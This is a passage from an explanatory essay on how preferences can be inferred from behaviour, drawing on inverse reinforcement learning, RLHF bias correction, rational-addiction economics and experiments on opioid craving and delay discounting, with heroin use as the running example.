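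The model gives a clear standard for helping someone only if system 2's reward function is what the person truly wants, which Peysakhovich states as an assumption. For a heroin user, this means assuming in advance that craving interferes with what the user wants and is not part of it.

### Learning how people choose from data

Each of these algorithms looks for biases that its programmers thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried instead to learn how an agent plans from its behaviour. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the student underestimated how long the work would take. An AI that attributed this to present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student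 could have the pleasure of writing it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a planner without assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This still allows explanations in which the planner and the reward function are both reversed, so they tried two ways to exclude those. The first was to give the algorithm the person's reward function for some tasks, so that it could learn the planner from those tasks and use it on others. The second was to assume that people are close to optimal. The algorithm first trained its planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the reward function together to fit the person's behaviour.

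The planner was a neural network with a built-in approximation of step-by-step planning. Shah and colleagues tested it on simulated people in random mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some were optimal. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a short way ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise, for twelve in all. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the maximum true reward an AI would earn if it planned perfectly with that function.

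| Simulated person | Network, assuming optimal choice | Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | Network, planner learned from tasks with known rewards | Exact planner, assuming near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
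| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards scored about 10 points higher on average than assuming Boltzmann choice. The method without known rewards averaged about 85% or 86%, also better than either fixed assumption. But using the network itself lowered performance. For an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

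That conclusion fits the people without noise. The exact planner earned at least 96% for most of them, even though it wrongly assumed they were close to optimal. With noise, it often failed, and its average fell below the learned planner's. A biased person in these mazes often still reached the best square, and an observer who knows which square is best needs to know little else. The mazes are therefore an easy test of systematic bias. A heroin user whose bias keeps leading them to the same bad outcome would be much harder to interpret.

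Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the person's moves after the walls had changed. In one test, they left out the initial training on optimal agents, and the resulting algorithm correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, more than any other method. But its inferred reward function earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the moves, yet its reward function earned 98.1%. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so an observer can know where someone is going without knowing which way they will turn. Still, the test shows that an algorithm can predict people well and be almost useless for helping them.

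Both ways of excluding the bad explanations have problems when applied to heroin use. An observer could learn how someone plans by watching them commute or shop for food, where their goals are fairly clear. But this would help only if the person made decisions about heroin in the same way, and Shah and colleagues say that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The other way, assuming that the person is close to optimal, would mean assuming that they mostly want the heroin they buy.

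### When a bias reveals more than good choices do

Chan and colleagues found that a bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants, if the observer knows exactly what the bias is.

They started from the Bellman equation, which defines optimal planning. In this equation, the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. They created biases by changing one part of the equation at a time. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality. Distorting the probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Distorting the rewards can make losses count for more than gains, and giving the future less weight makes a person short-sighted.

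A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. An optimal person buys heroin every day whether buying is worth one unit or three units more to them than not buying. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a rationality constant of 1 buys on 73% of days if the difference is one unit and 95% if it is three, so an observer who knows the constant can tell the two cases apart. Chan and colleagues proved that in some situations of this kind, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function and Boltzmann behaviour reveals it completely.

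Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. In one of their grids, an optimal agent always heads for a large reward and ignores a smaller one nearby. A short-sighted agent goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell whether it is. In a driving simulation, an observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching this driver halved the observer's uncertainty, which is equivalent to ruling out two of the four reward functions.

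In small random environments, every bias except the distortion of gains and losses had at least one strength at which preferences were easier to infer than from optimal behaviour. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so bias does not help in general. A heroin user's bias would help if it made their behaviour depend more on what they want. A craving so strong that they buy heroin regardless of what they want makes their behaviour less informative about their preferences.

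Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harms an observer's inferences far more than using the right model improves them. Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model can avoid much of this harm. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning limit and steep discounting, was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

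This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. That is partly because their proof considers the worst possible reward function, while the observer in the random environments had to choose among only 64 reward functions and was judged on its average performance. A short list makes the problem easier, as long as the true reward function is on it.

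The observer may also know what someone wants and need to work out their bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for biases of attention. Their simulated drivers all wanted to reach a goal without hitting anything, but some tended to overlook traffic cones, ice or parked cars. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to estimate from 125 drives how much each one tended to overlook each hazard.

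The algorithm estimated the tendency to ignore cones better than the tendency to ignore parked cars, although the penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a car. In the model, people pay attention to whatever matters most for their plans, so the danger of a parked car usually outweighs a tendency to overlook it. As a result, a bias shows less in behavior when its consequences could be more serious. If the same were true of heroin, users would attend closely to the risk of overdose, and any tendency to ignore it would rarely affect what they do. The model assumes that people direct their attention this sensibly, which is doubtful in addiction.

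### Weighting each human judgement

AI companies face a related problem when they train language models on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. The company then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model is usually based on the assumption that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, where β measures how reliably they choose the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, notes that giving each person their own β, as some researchers do, cannot capture how reliability changes with context.

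*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, gives every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The reward model largely ignores the suspicious choice.

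The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. They created the human judgements artificially, so that three out of four favoured the biased answer. An untrained model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. After ordinary training with a fixed β, accuracy fell to about 1.8%, because the model learned to prefer whatever most judgements favoured. With a separate β for each comparison, accuracy rose to 67.6%, and it was still 53.5% when five out of six judgements were biased.

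Most of this success depended on how well the judge detected each bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. For some biases, the judge was systematically wrong about which answer was the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct this by reversing its scores. Those labels settle whether people are pursuing a goal or its opposite, which Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations leave open.

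If the method were applied to heroin, the judge's opinion would decide the result. Suppose someone buys heroin on nine days out of ten. If the judge blames craving for the purchases and gives each a β of 0.02, but gives the one day of abstaining 0.98, the algorithm infers that the person prefers to abstain. If the judge thinks that the purchases reflect what the person wants and that the person abstained out of shame, the algorithm infers from the same record that the person prefers to use heroin.

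The researchers accept that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do it only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a fair defence for their test questions, which have known correct answers or a recognised measure of bias, but there is no comparable answer or measure for whether a particular person wants heroin.

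### The reward function that the experimenter wrote

In all the simulations that recover a reward function, the experimenter first wrote the function that the algorithm had to find. The experimenter usually wrote the biases too, often with the same equations that the algorithm later used to infer them. Success therefore shows that an algorithm can find the right explanation within a family of possible people, but not that real people belong to that family.

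The algorithm cannot show that all of its explanations are false. Suppose a heroin user buys out of habit whenever they pass a certain corner, without weighing anything up. An algorithm that considers only noisy, naive and sophisticated planners will still divide all of the probability among those three. The 0.59 in Evans and colleagues' example likewise assumes that one of the explanations considered is true. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that their work also assumes a person's policy stays fixed. But heroin users develop tolerance, try to stop and learn from relapses.

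Studying real people avoids the need for artificial biases, but their true preferences are unknown. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove a simulated car through traffic. Standard IRL assumes that people plan all the way ahead, but Kim and colleagues combined several planners that looked different distances ahead and shared one reward function. They let the mixture of planners change with the situation.

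This raised the share of actions the algorithm predicted correctly from 54.9% to 64.7% for the pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the drivers. Measures of how far ahead people looked were also related to their self-reported anxiety in the pedestrian task and impulsivity in the driving task, which suggests that the planners captured something real about how people plan. But the inferred reward function was consistent with the one standard IRL had found, and there was no independent record of what each participant wanted to check it against.

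## Market data: can addiction be explained as rational choice?

Market data show what people buy and how they react when prices change. Economists have used these data to test whether addicts plan ahead, mostly by studying purchases of cigarettes, which are legal and heavily taxed. Many smokers seem to plan ahead, but this does not show that they are better off smoking.

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts have stable preferences, anticipate the effects of their choices and follow the plan that maximizes their utility over time. In their theory, addicts plan competently, and addiction arises from a reward function in which the value of a dose depends on past use.

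### How past use changes the value of a dose

A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much of the addictive good they consume, y is how much of everything else they consume, and S is a stock that represents the lasting effects of past use. The stock grows with each dose and fades at a rate d:

dS/dt = c − dS

If someone takes 10 doses a month and a fifth of the stock fades each month, the stock levels off at 50. If they then stop, it falls to 40 after one month and 32 after two. The person chooses c and y to maximise total utility over their life,

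U = ∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

within what they can afford. The number σ is their discount rate, so a higher σ means they care less about the future.

The stock explains two familiar features of addiction, tolerance and reinforcement. Suppose a novice scores 0 in a month without the drug and 3 in a month with it, while a habitual user scores −6 without it and −1 with it. The habitual user enjoys the same dose less, which is tolerance. But the dose improves their month by 5, compared with 3 for the novice, so they have more reason to take it. More use now therefore leads to more use later, which is reinforcement.

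A forward-looking person also counts the harm that each dose will do to their later health and earnings. Becker and Murphy call the market price plus this later harm the full price. The full price rises as the stock grows, which discourages use. A person is therefore potentially addicted only if the growing pull of the drug outweighs its growing full price:

(σ + 2d) × a > b

Here a is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of another dose, and b is how quickly the harm from each further unit increases. Becker and Murphy call this condition adjacent complementarity. If a and b are both 1 and the stock fades at 30% a year, someone with a discount rate of 10% gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 on the left side and is not potentially addicted, while someone with a discount rate of 50% gets 1.1 and is potentially addicted. So the theory agrees with the common view that impatient people are more prone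 to harmful addictions.

When the complementarity is strong, there can be a critical level of the stock. Above it, use rises, perhaps to a high steady level, and below it, use falls to zero. Becker and Murphy argue that this is why few people smoke only a little.

### Addicted, unhappy and rational

In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts can be miserable without having made a mistake. Suppose the habitual user above has a monthly discount factor of 0.95. If they continue, they score −1 every month, for a discounted total of −1/0.05 = −20. If they quit, they score −6 in the first month and the discomfort fades by a fifth each month after that, for a discounted total of −6/(1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = −25. Continuing is therefore the better choice, even though someone who had never used the drug would score 0.

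Starting may have been rational too. If the drug gave this person relief worth 30 during a period of extreme stress, the whole episode, including the addiction that followed, was worth 30 − 20 = 10. They could wish that the stress had never happened and still have chosen rationally each time they took the drug. Becker and Murphy accept that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, but say that these people would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from using.

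If a clinic halved the discomfort of withdrawal, quitting would be worth −12.5, and this person would quit at once. This is how Becker and Murphy interpret smokers who say they want to stop but can't. They compare these smokers to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that such people will change when they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term losses. Failed attempts to quit are also rational if the person is trying different methods to find one that works.

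Quitting "cold turkey", or all at once, also fits the theory. In a strong addiction, a dose today is more valuable to someone who plans to use heavily later than to someone who plans to stop. The best plan is then either heavy use or none, so a small change in circumstances can move someone abruptly from one to the other.

These explanations show that misery, failed attempts to quit and sudden quitting do not prove that someone is irrational, but they do not establish that real addicts have the preferences in the model. To test the theory, economists needed a prediction that other theories did not share.

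### The test on American cigarette sales

The theory predicts that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarette prices to rise. They expect to smoke less after the increase, so building up the stock of past smoking is less worthwhile. A myopic smoker, who ignores the future, would not react until the price changed.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this reaction in annual cigarette sales across US states from 1955 to 1985. Their method relates each year's sales to the sales of the years before and after:

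C(t) = θ C(t−1) + γθ C(t+1) + φ P(t) + other influences

C is sales, P is the price and γ is the discount factor. The number θ measures how strongly smoking in one year adds to the value of smoking in the next. It appears twice because this year's smoking is worth more if the person smoked last year, and also if they will smoke next year. The second effect lies in the future, so γ reduces it, and for a myopic smoker γ is zero.

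Dividing the coefficient on next year's sales by the coefficient on last year's therefore estimates the discount factor, γ. If the coefficients were 0.4 for last year and 0.3 for next year, γ would be 0.75, a discount rate of 33% a year. If next year's coefficient were 0.2 instead, the rate would be 100%. A modest error in one coefficient can therefore make smokers look far more or less patient than they are.

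This year's smoking also affects next year's, so simply comparing the two would not show whether people look ahead. Becker and colleagues therefore used future prices to predict next year's sales. They found that higher past and future prices both reduced current smoking, as the theory predicts, and that smokers responded almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run. The illustrative coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 imply a similar pattern, with about 54% of the eventual fall in smoking coming in the first year after a permanent price rise. Becker and Murphy cite an earlier version of this work in which a 10% price rise eventually reduced smoking by about 6%.

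In an interview, *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy said that this evidence, more than anything else, had convinced him and his colleagues that they were on to something. But he described people as mostly, not completely, rational. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) had found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more myopically than others.

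### Rational addiction to milk

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, which nobody considers addictive. The test indicated that people were rationally addicted to all three.

One reason is serial correlation, the tendency of sales in one period to resemble sales in the next. Suppose milk sales are 10% above average one year. Habits and family sizes change slowly, so sales are likely to be about 9% above average the next year, apart from random changes. If an economist fits an equation that explains each year's sales by sales in the year before and the year after, both get a coefficient of about 0.5. Next year's sales help to explain this year's only because the two are similar, not because anyone is planning ahead. But equal coefficients imply a discount factor of 1, so milk drinkers appear to be addicted and to care about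 next year as much as this one.

Using prices to predict next year's sales should prevent this error, but only if prices change for reasons unrelated to demand. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that a false result was likely if even a small part of the variation in prices was related to demand. It was also likely if sales were highly serially correlated, or if the economist used more price variables than the method required or imposed some common restrictions on the equation. They concluded that a series of sales figures will often not be enough to distinguish rational addiction from serial correlation.

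In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, a version of which appeared in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021, Dragone and Raggi note that the false result seems more likely when the data are aggregated as well as serially correlated. State cigarette sales are aggregated, and they usually change gradually, even though a single smoker may quit overnight.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found further problems with the cigarette test. Smokers could rarely have known about price changes a year in advance, since only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 were passed that early. Prices may also have risen because smoking was declining, as manufacturers and governments tried to protect their revenue. When Gruber and Köszegi replaced prices with taxes, they found that over the original period, higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year, the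 opposite of what the theory predicts. The effect was also in the wrong direction when they allowed for a separate trend in each state.

### Smoking less before a tax takes effect

Gruber and Köszegi then designed a better test. They looked at the months after a legislature had approved a cigarette tax but before it took effect, when smokers could know that prices would soon rise. They found 68 tax changes with at least one full month between the two dates.

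People stocked up on cigarettes before the tax rose, so someone who looked only at sales might have concluded that the coming tax made them smoke more. In November 1988, California approved an increase in its cigarette tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack, to take effect in January. Sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6.

To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Köszegi used US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. With about 4 million births a year, they could estimate smoking month by month in most states. When a state approved a tax that would raise prices by 10%, these women smoked about 1.8% less before it took effect. Allowing for a separate trend in each state reduced the estimate to about 1.5%.

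This is much stronger evidence that smokers look ahead, though women who have just given birth are not typical smokers. The women might also have been reacting to anti-smoking publicity around the new tax, or become less willing to admit that they smoked. Gruber and Köszegi checked Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax rises and found no increase in anti-smoking advertising. They also found that the size of the coming tax mattered, but the announcement itself had no significant effect.

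The result is evidence against complete myopia, but it does not show that smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to the same theory and found that present-biased smokers would also cut down in advance.

Two hypothetical smokers show why. Each gets 5 units of enjoyment from smoking this month, and smoking now will add 4 units to next month's enjoyment if they still smoke then. Smoking this month will later cause 8 units of harm to the rational smoker and 12 to the present-biased smoker, who gives all future enjoyment and harm half weight.

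| | Rational smoker | Present-biased smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of smoking now, if they expect to smoke next month | 5 − 8 + 4 = 1 | 5 − 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Value of smoking now, if they expect to have quit by then | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 |
| Value of smoking now without the bias, if they expect to smoke next month | 1 | 5 − 12 + 4 = −3 |

A rational smoker and a present-biased smoker both smoke this month. If the government announces a tax that will make them quit next month, both stop immediately. But the tax takes something worthwhile from the rational smoker, while it stops the present-biased smoker from doing something that makes them worse off by their own long-run standards.

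In principle, an economist could distinguish the two theories by comparing how people respond to price rises one, two or three months away, because present bias affects these responses differently. Gruber and Köszegi's data were not precise enough for this comparison. Their estimate of the overall response was only 2.3 times its standard error, so they could not usefully break it down by month.

Gruber and Köszegi favoured present bias for other reasons, including smokers' poor predictions of their own behaviour. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), Gruber and Köszegi claimed that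 the available evidence fits present bias at least as well as the rational theory. But a rational person who underestimates how addictive cigarettes are could make the same poor predictions.

### Two taxes from the same data

If smokers are rational, the government has no reason to protect them from themselves, so a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate of 33 cents a pack for this harm, which excludes second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. The highest estimates they cite for those two costs add 70 and 72 cents, for a total of $1.75 a pack.

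If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi counted only the harm from early death. They assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early and valued a year at the end of life at about $99,000, which gives a cost of $30.45 a pack. If smokers have a mild bias and give everything beyond the current month a tenth less weight, they ignore a tenth of that cost, or about $3.05 a pack.

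The best extra tax is less than $3.05 because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less today to restrain their future self. How much less depends on d, the share of the stock that fades each month, and on λ, how much current smoking rises with the stock. With β as the weight on the future and no other discounting, the formula is

tax = $30.45 × (1 − β) × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + λ)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

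The extra tax is $3.05 × 0.32/0.572 = $1.70 when β is 0.9, d is 0.6 and λ is 0.7. Other plausible values gave results from 33 cents to $2.89, but the lowest figure requires smoking to adjust to a new price much more slowly than it did in the data. Gruber and Köszegi therefore set a lower bound of roughly $1.

| Harm to others included | Best tax if smokers are rational | Best tax if smokers are present-biased |
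|---|---|---|
| Narrow estimate | $0.33 | at least about $1.33 |
| With the highest estimates for second-hand smoke and low birth weight | $1.75 | at least about $2.75 |

The average tax at the time was 65 cents. On the narrow estimate, it should be cut if the rational theory is right and at least doubled if the present-biased theory is. A naive smoker would need an even higher tax.

The difference comes from the value of β, which Gruber and Köszegi took from psychological experiments rather than from cigarette data. If β is 1, the extra tax is zero. They also assumed the government should serve the smoker's long-run preferences. They defended this partly by showing that a small tax would benefit a present-biased person as judged at every point in their life, including when they want to smoke. This defence works only if the person is present-biased.

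Gruber and Köszegi doubt that smokers who want more self-control could buy it on the market instead of relying on a tax. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling a drug that relieved the pain.

### Heroin and the limits of price data

These tests depend on tax and sales records, which do not exist for illegal heroin. Becker and Murphy noted in 1988 that smoking and drinking were the only harmful addictions researchers had studied extensively with data. Their theory predicts that severe, permanent penalties would greatly reduce heroin use in the long run by raising its cost. A brief police crackdown, or the first year of a permanent ban, might have little effect.

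They also discuss American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after returning home, although many did not, and others became dependent on alcohol instead. In Becker and Murphy's theory, the stress of war temporarily raised the value of the drug, and some soldiers built up a large enough stock to remain addicted when the stress ended. This fits what happened, but going home would also have helped if the drugs and reminders of drugs that surrounded the soldiers in Vietnam had provoked cravings that overrode what they wanted.

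A response to price is not strong evidence of rationality either. Suppose a user spends $100 a day on heroin, regardless of its price or their own preferences. If the price of a dose rises from $10 to $12.50, they buy eight doses instead of ten. They buy less because they run out of money, not because they have weighed the costs and benefits.

Data on cigarettes may also be a poor guide to heroin use. The worst harms of smoking usually come decades later, while a heroin user may face withdrawal within a day. A smoker who cuts down before a tax rise has shown some ability to act on a plan, but we can infer little from this about what a person in withdrawal can do.

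### What the rational theory gets right

Becker and Murphy were right to challenge the idea that addicts ignore the future. They cite an estimate that in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% relative to what it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though most of the harm to them would have come decades later. Small increases in liquor taxes also greatly reduced deaths from liver cirrhosis, a rough measure of heavy drinking.

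The theory is also useful because it limits how economists can explain behavior. An economist who can invent a new bias for every puzzling purchase can explain anything, and might recommend overriding any choice they dislike. Becker and Murphy kept preferences stable and made a prediction about future prices that could have proved false. Gruber and Köszegi's model keeps the theory's account of past use and changes only how people discount the future.

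But the rational theory is flexible. It allows any discount rate, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether someone who entirely neglects the future should be called rational. To explain binge eating, they add a second stock, body weight, which discourages eating while the stock of past eating encourages it. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they make it harder to find behaviour the theory could not explain. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair is the extreme case, because it can explain any behaviour as rational.

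Sales data can still rule out particular theories. If smokers cut down before a tax takes effect, they are not completely myopic. If heroin users bought less as soon as they learned of a future price rise, it would be hard to claim that craving alone determined what they bought. With more precise data, an economist might even be able to measure present bias, but only with a correct model of how past use affects enjoyment, because choices alone do not generally identify a discount factor.

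Sales data cannot show whether a person would be better off without the drug, so they cannot be used to test Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts would be unhappier if someone stopped them from using. If a tax led a heroin user to stop, the sales figures would be the same whether the user was grateful a year later or still missed the drug.

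## Controlled experiments on craving, commitment and incentives

Sales data combine the purchases of many people, whose circumstances often change in several ways at once. In an experiment, a researcher can offer the same person the same choice twice and change one thing in between. Badger, Bickel and colleagues varied whether the person was craving a drug in *Altered states* (2007).

### The price of the same dose

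*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study by Badger and colleagues of 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute opioid that prevents withdrawal. The participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive in five days. Their median value for the extra dose was $60 just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving, and $35 just after it, when they were satisfied.

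Impatience does not easily explain the difference. The cash and the dose were both five days away, so someone who gave the future half as much weight as the present would halve the value of both and name the same price. The participants would also need the extra dose equally in both cases, because their next regular dose would be overdue by then. The cases differed only in the participants' condition when they chose.

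Badger and colleagues concluded that addicts underestimate the effects of craving when they are not craving. Participants valued an immediate extra dose at $75 when craving. If that is what a dose is worth to someone who needs it, participants underestimated its value by $40 when satisfied and by $15 when craving. The Stanford Center on Longevity suggests this may be because people's memory of the pain of craving soon fades.

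But $75 may not be the right standard, because someone who is not craving may be better at comparing a few hours of relief with everything else the money could buy. Suppose a clinic sold extra doses for $50 and patients had to order them five days ahead. The median participant would order one when craving and refuse one when satisfied. An observer who saw only one of these choices would conclude that the dose was worth more than $50 to this person, or less, depending on whether the person was craving at the time.

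### Whether craving changes patience or value

The same six researchers had studied how craving affects patience in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin and money* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002). They gave 13 patients five days' worth of buprenorphine in one dose, which prevents withdrawal for about four days. On the fifth day, the patients made hypothetical choices between a reward now and a larger one later, either in mild withdrawal or two hours after another dose. The later reward was $1,000, $3,000 or $10,000, or heroin worth that much, delayed by between a week and 25 years.

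The patients discounted both heroin and money more steeply in withdrawal. Another 13 people had joined the experiment but dropped out or failed to stay off opioids. Giordano and colleagues thought these people would have chosen similarly, because they were about the same age as the patients who finished and had used heroin for about as long. But the patients who finished had stayed off other opioids for eight weeks, so they may have been unusually good at resisting craving. The two experiments had the same number of participants and lasted equally long, so they may not be independent evidence.

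Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*. Going without opioids increased discounting by 0.42 to 1.72 standard deviations, but the reviewers found only three human studies, and two of those asked heroin users to imagine being in withdrawal. The results for nicotine were weaker. Only four of 11 studies concluded that smokers discounted more steeply when they had not smoked, and the reviewers judged that the effect is probably small at most.

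They also point out that deprivation may change how much people value a reward without changing how they discount delays. Suppose someone values a reward a week away at 1/(1 + 0.05 × 7), or 74%, of its immediate value. When well, they would accept $74 today instead of $100 in a week. In withdrawal, money today can buy relief, so suppose each dollar today is worth one and a half times as much to them as usual. They would now accept $49. An observer who assumes a dollar is always worth the same would calculate that their discount rate had risen from 0.05 to about 0.15 a day, although they are as patient as before.

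Choices at several delays could reveal the mistake. The sum the person would accept falls by a third at every delay if money today has become more valuable, but falls by more at longer delays if the person has become less patient.

Whether deprivation makes a drug more attractive can also depend on the circumstances. Downey and colleagues describe an experiment in which smokers went without cigarettes for 24 hours, then stayed in a laboratory where they could smoke only the cigarettes they earned. They became more likely to choose cigarettes now over money later. In another experiment, researchers paid smokers to abstain for several days, and the smokers became less likely to choose the cigarettes, perhaps because they were more motivated to quit. Only 11 smokers remained at the end of one experiment and 13 at the end of the other.

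Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, tested more directly how craving affects the value people place on goods. They asked 29 people in methadone treatment to bid up to $15 for snacks and household goods. Most attended two sessions, one shortly after a dose of methadone and the other about a day after a dose. At the end of each session, the researchers carried out one randomly chosen bid, so participants had a reason to bid honestly. Each participant had already rated how much every item reminded them of using drugs.

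Participants bid more for items they associated with drugs when their craving was stronger, but not for other items they found equally desirable. When craving rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, bids for the most drug-related items rose by about $1.21 more than bids for the least related ones. After adjusting for the day, the difference was $0.80, which is only just statistically significant. Bad moods did not explain the effect.

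This suggests that craving does not simply make people careless with money. Biernacki and colleagues describe craving as a change in a person's utility function. Their data fit that description, but the same bids would result if the person's reward function stayed the same and their planner exaggerated the value of anything related to the drug.

### Which came first

In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) offered 56 heroin users and 60 non-users of similar age choices between a smaller sum at once ($11 to $80) and a larger sum ($25 to $85) after a week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The heroin users' discount rates were on average twice those of the non-users.

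Suppose the discount rates were 0.0125 a day for the control group and 0.025 for the heroin users. Then $80 in 40 days would be worth 80/1.5 = $53 today to someone in the control group and 80/2 = $40 to a heroin user. If both could have $45 today instead, only the heroin user would take it.

The experiment does not show that heroin made people impatient, because everyone in the heroin group was already addicted. Impatient people may be more likely to try heroin, or poverty may make people both impatient and more likely to use drugs. Some of the heroin users may also have been in mild withdrawal. Researchers can learn more about whether impatience or drug use comes first by testing people's patience before they start using a drug, which is easier with cigarettes than with heroin.

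Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, followed 1,668 young people in four European countries from age 14 to 22. Participants whose discount rates were about 2.7 times as high as others' were 7% more likely to start smoking occasionally. Smoking did not predict any later change in discount rates, which suggests that impatience comes before smoking.

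Dali and colleagues did not find that impatience predicted who would go from occasional to daily smoking, but it may matter just as much at that stage as it does for starting. They estimated a 9% increase for the step to daily smoking, with a range from a 1% decrease to a 21% increase, compared with a 7% increase for starting.

Earlier, Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, found that ex-smokers discount money about as much as people who have never smoked, and less than current smokers. They suggested that smoking may make people impatient until they quit, or that patient smokers may be more likely to quit. The findings of Dali and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least for young people.

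Treatment may still change how patient people are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Persons With Drug Addictions Who Live in the Moment May Benefit Most From Certain Treatments* describes an analysis of five studies of 222 people addicted to stimulants, heroin or tobacco. The people who discounted the future most at the start became much more patient during treatment, and the others changed little. Some of this difference could be statistical, because people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

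A higher discount rate also does not show that someone chooses badly, because Becker and Murphy's rational addicts can have any discount rate. To find present bias, an observer has to look for people who make a plan and then abandon it, or who are willing to pay for help keeping it.

### Paying people not to use

Some people think addicts do not choose at all. Heyman (2017) sets out the reasoning, which begins with Socrates' view that nobody willingly does what they think is bad for them. By this reasoning, if someone wants to abstain but relapses, their drug use must be compulsive. More than 400 years ago, British clergy described alcoholism as a disease that robbed people of reason.

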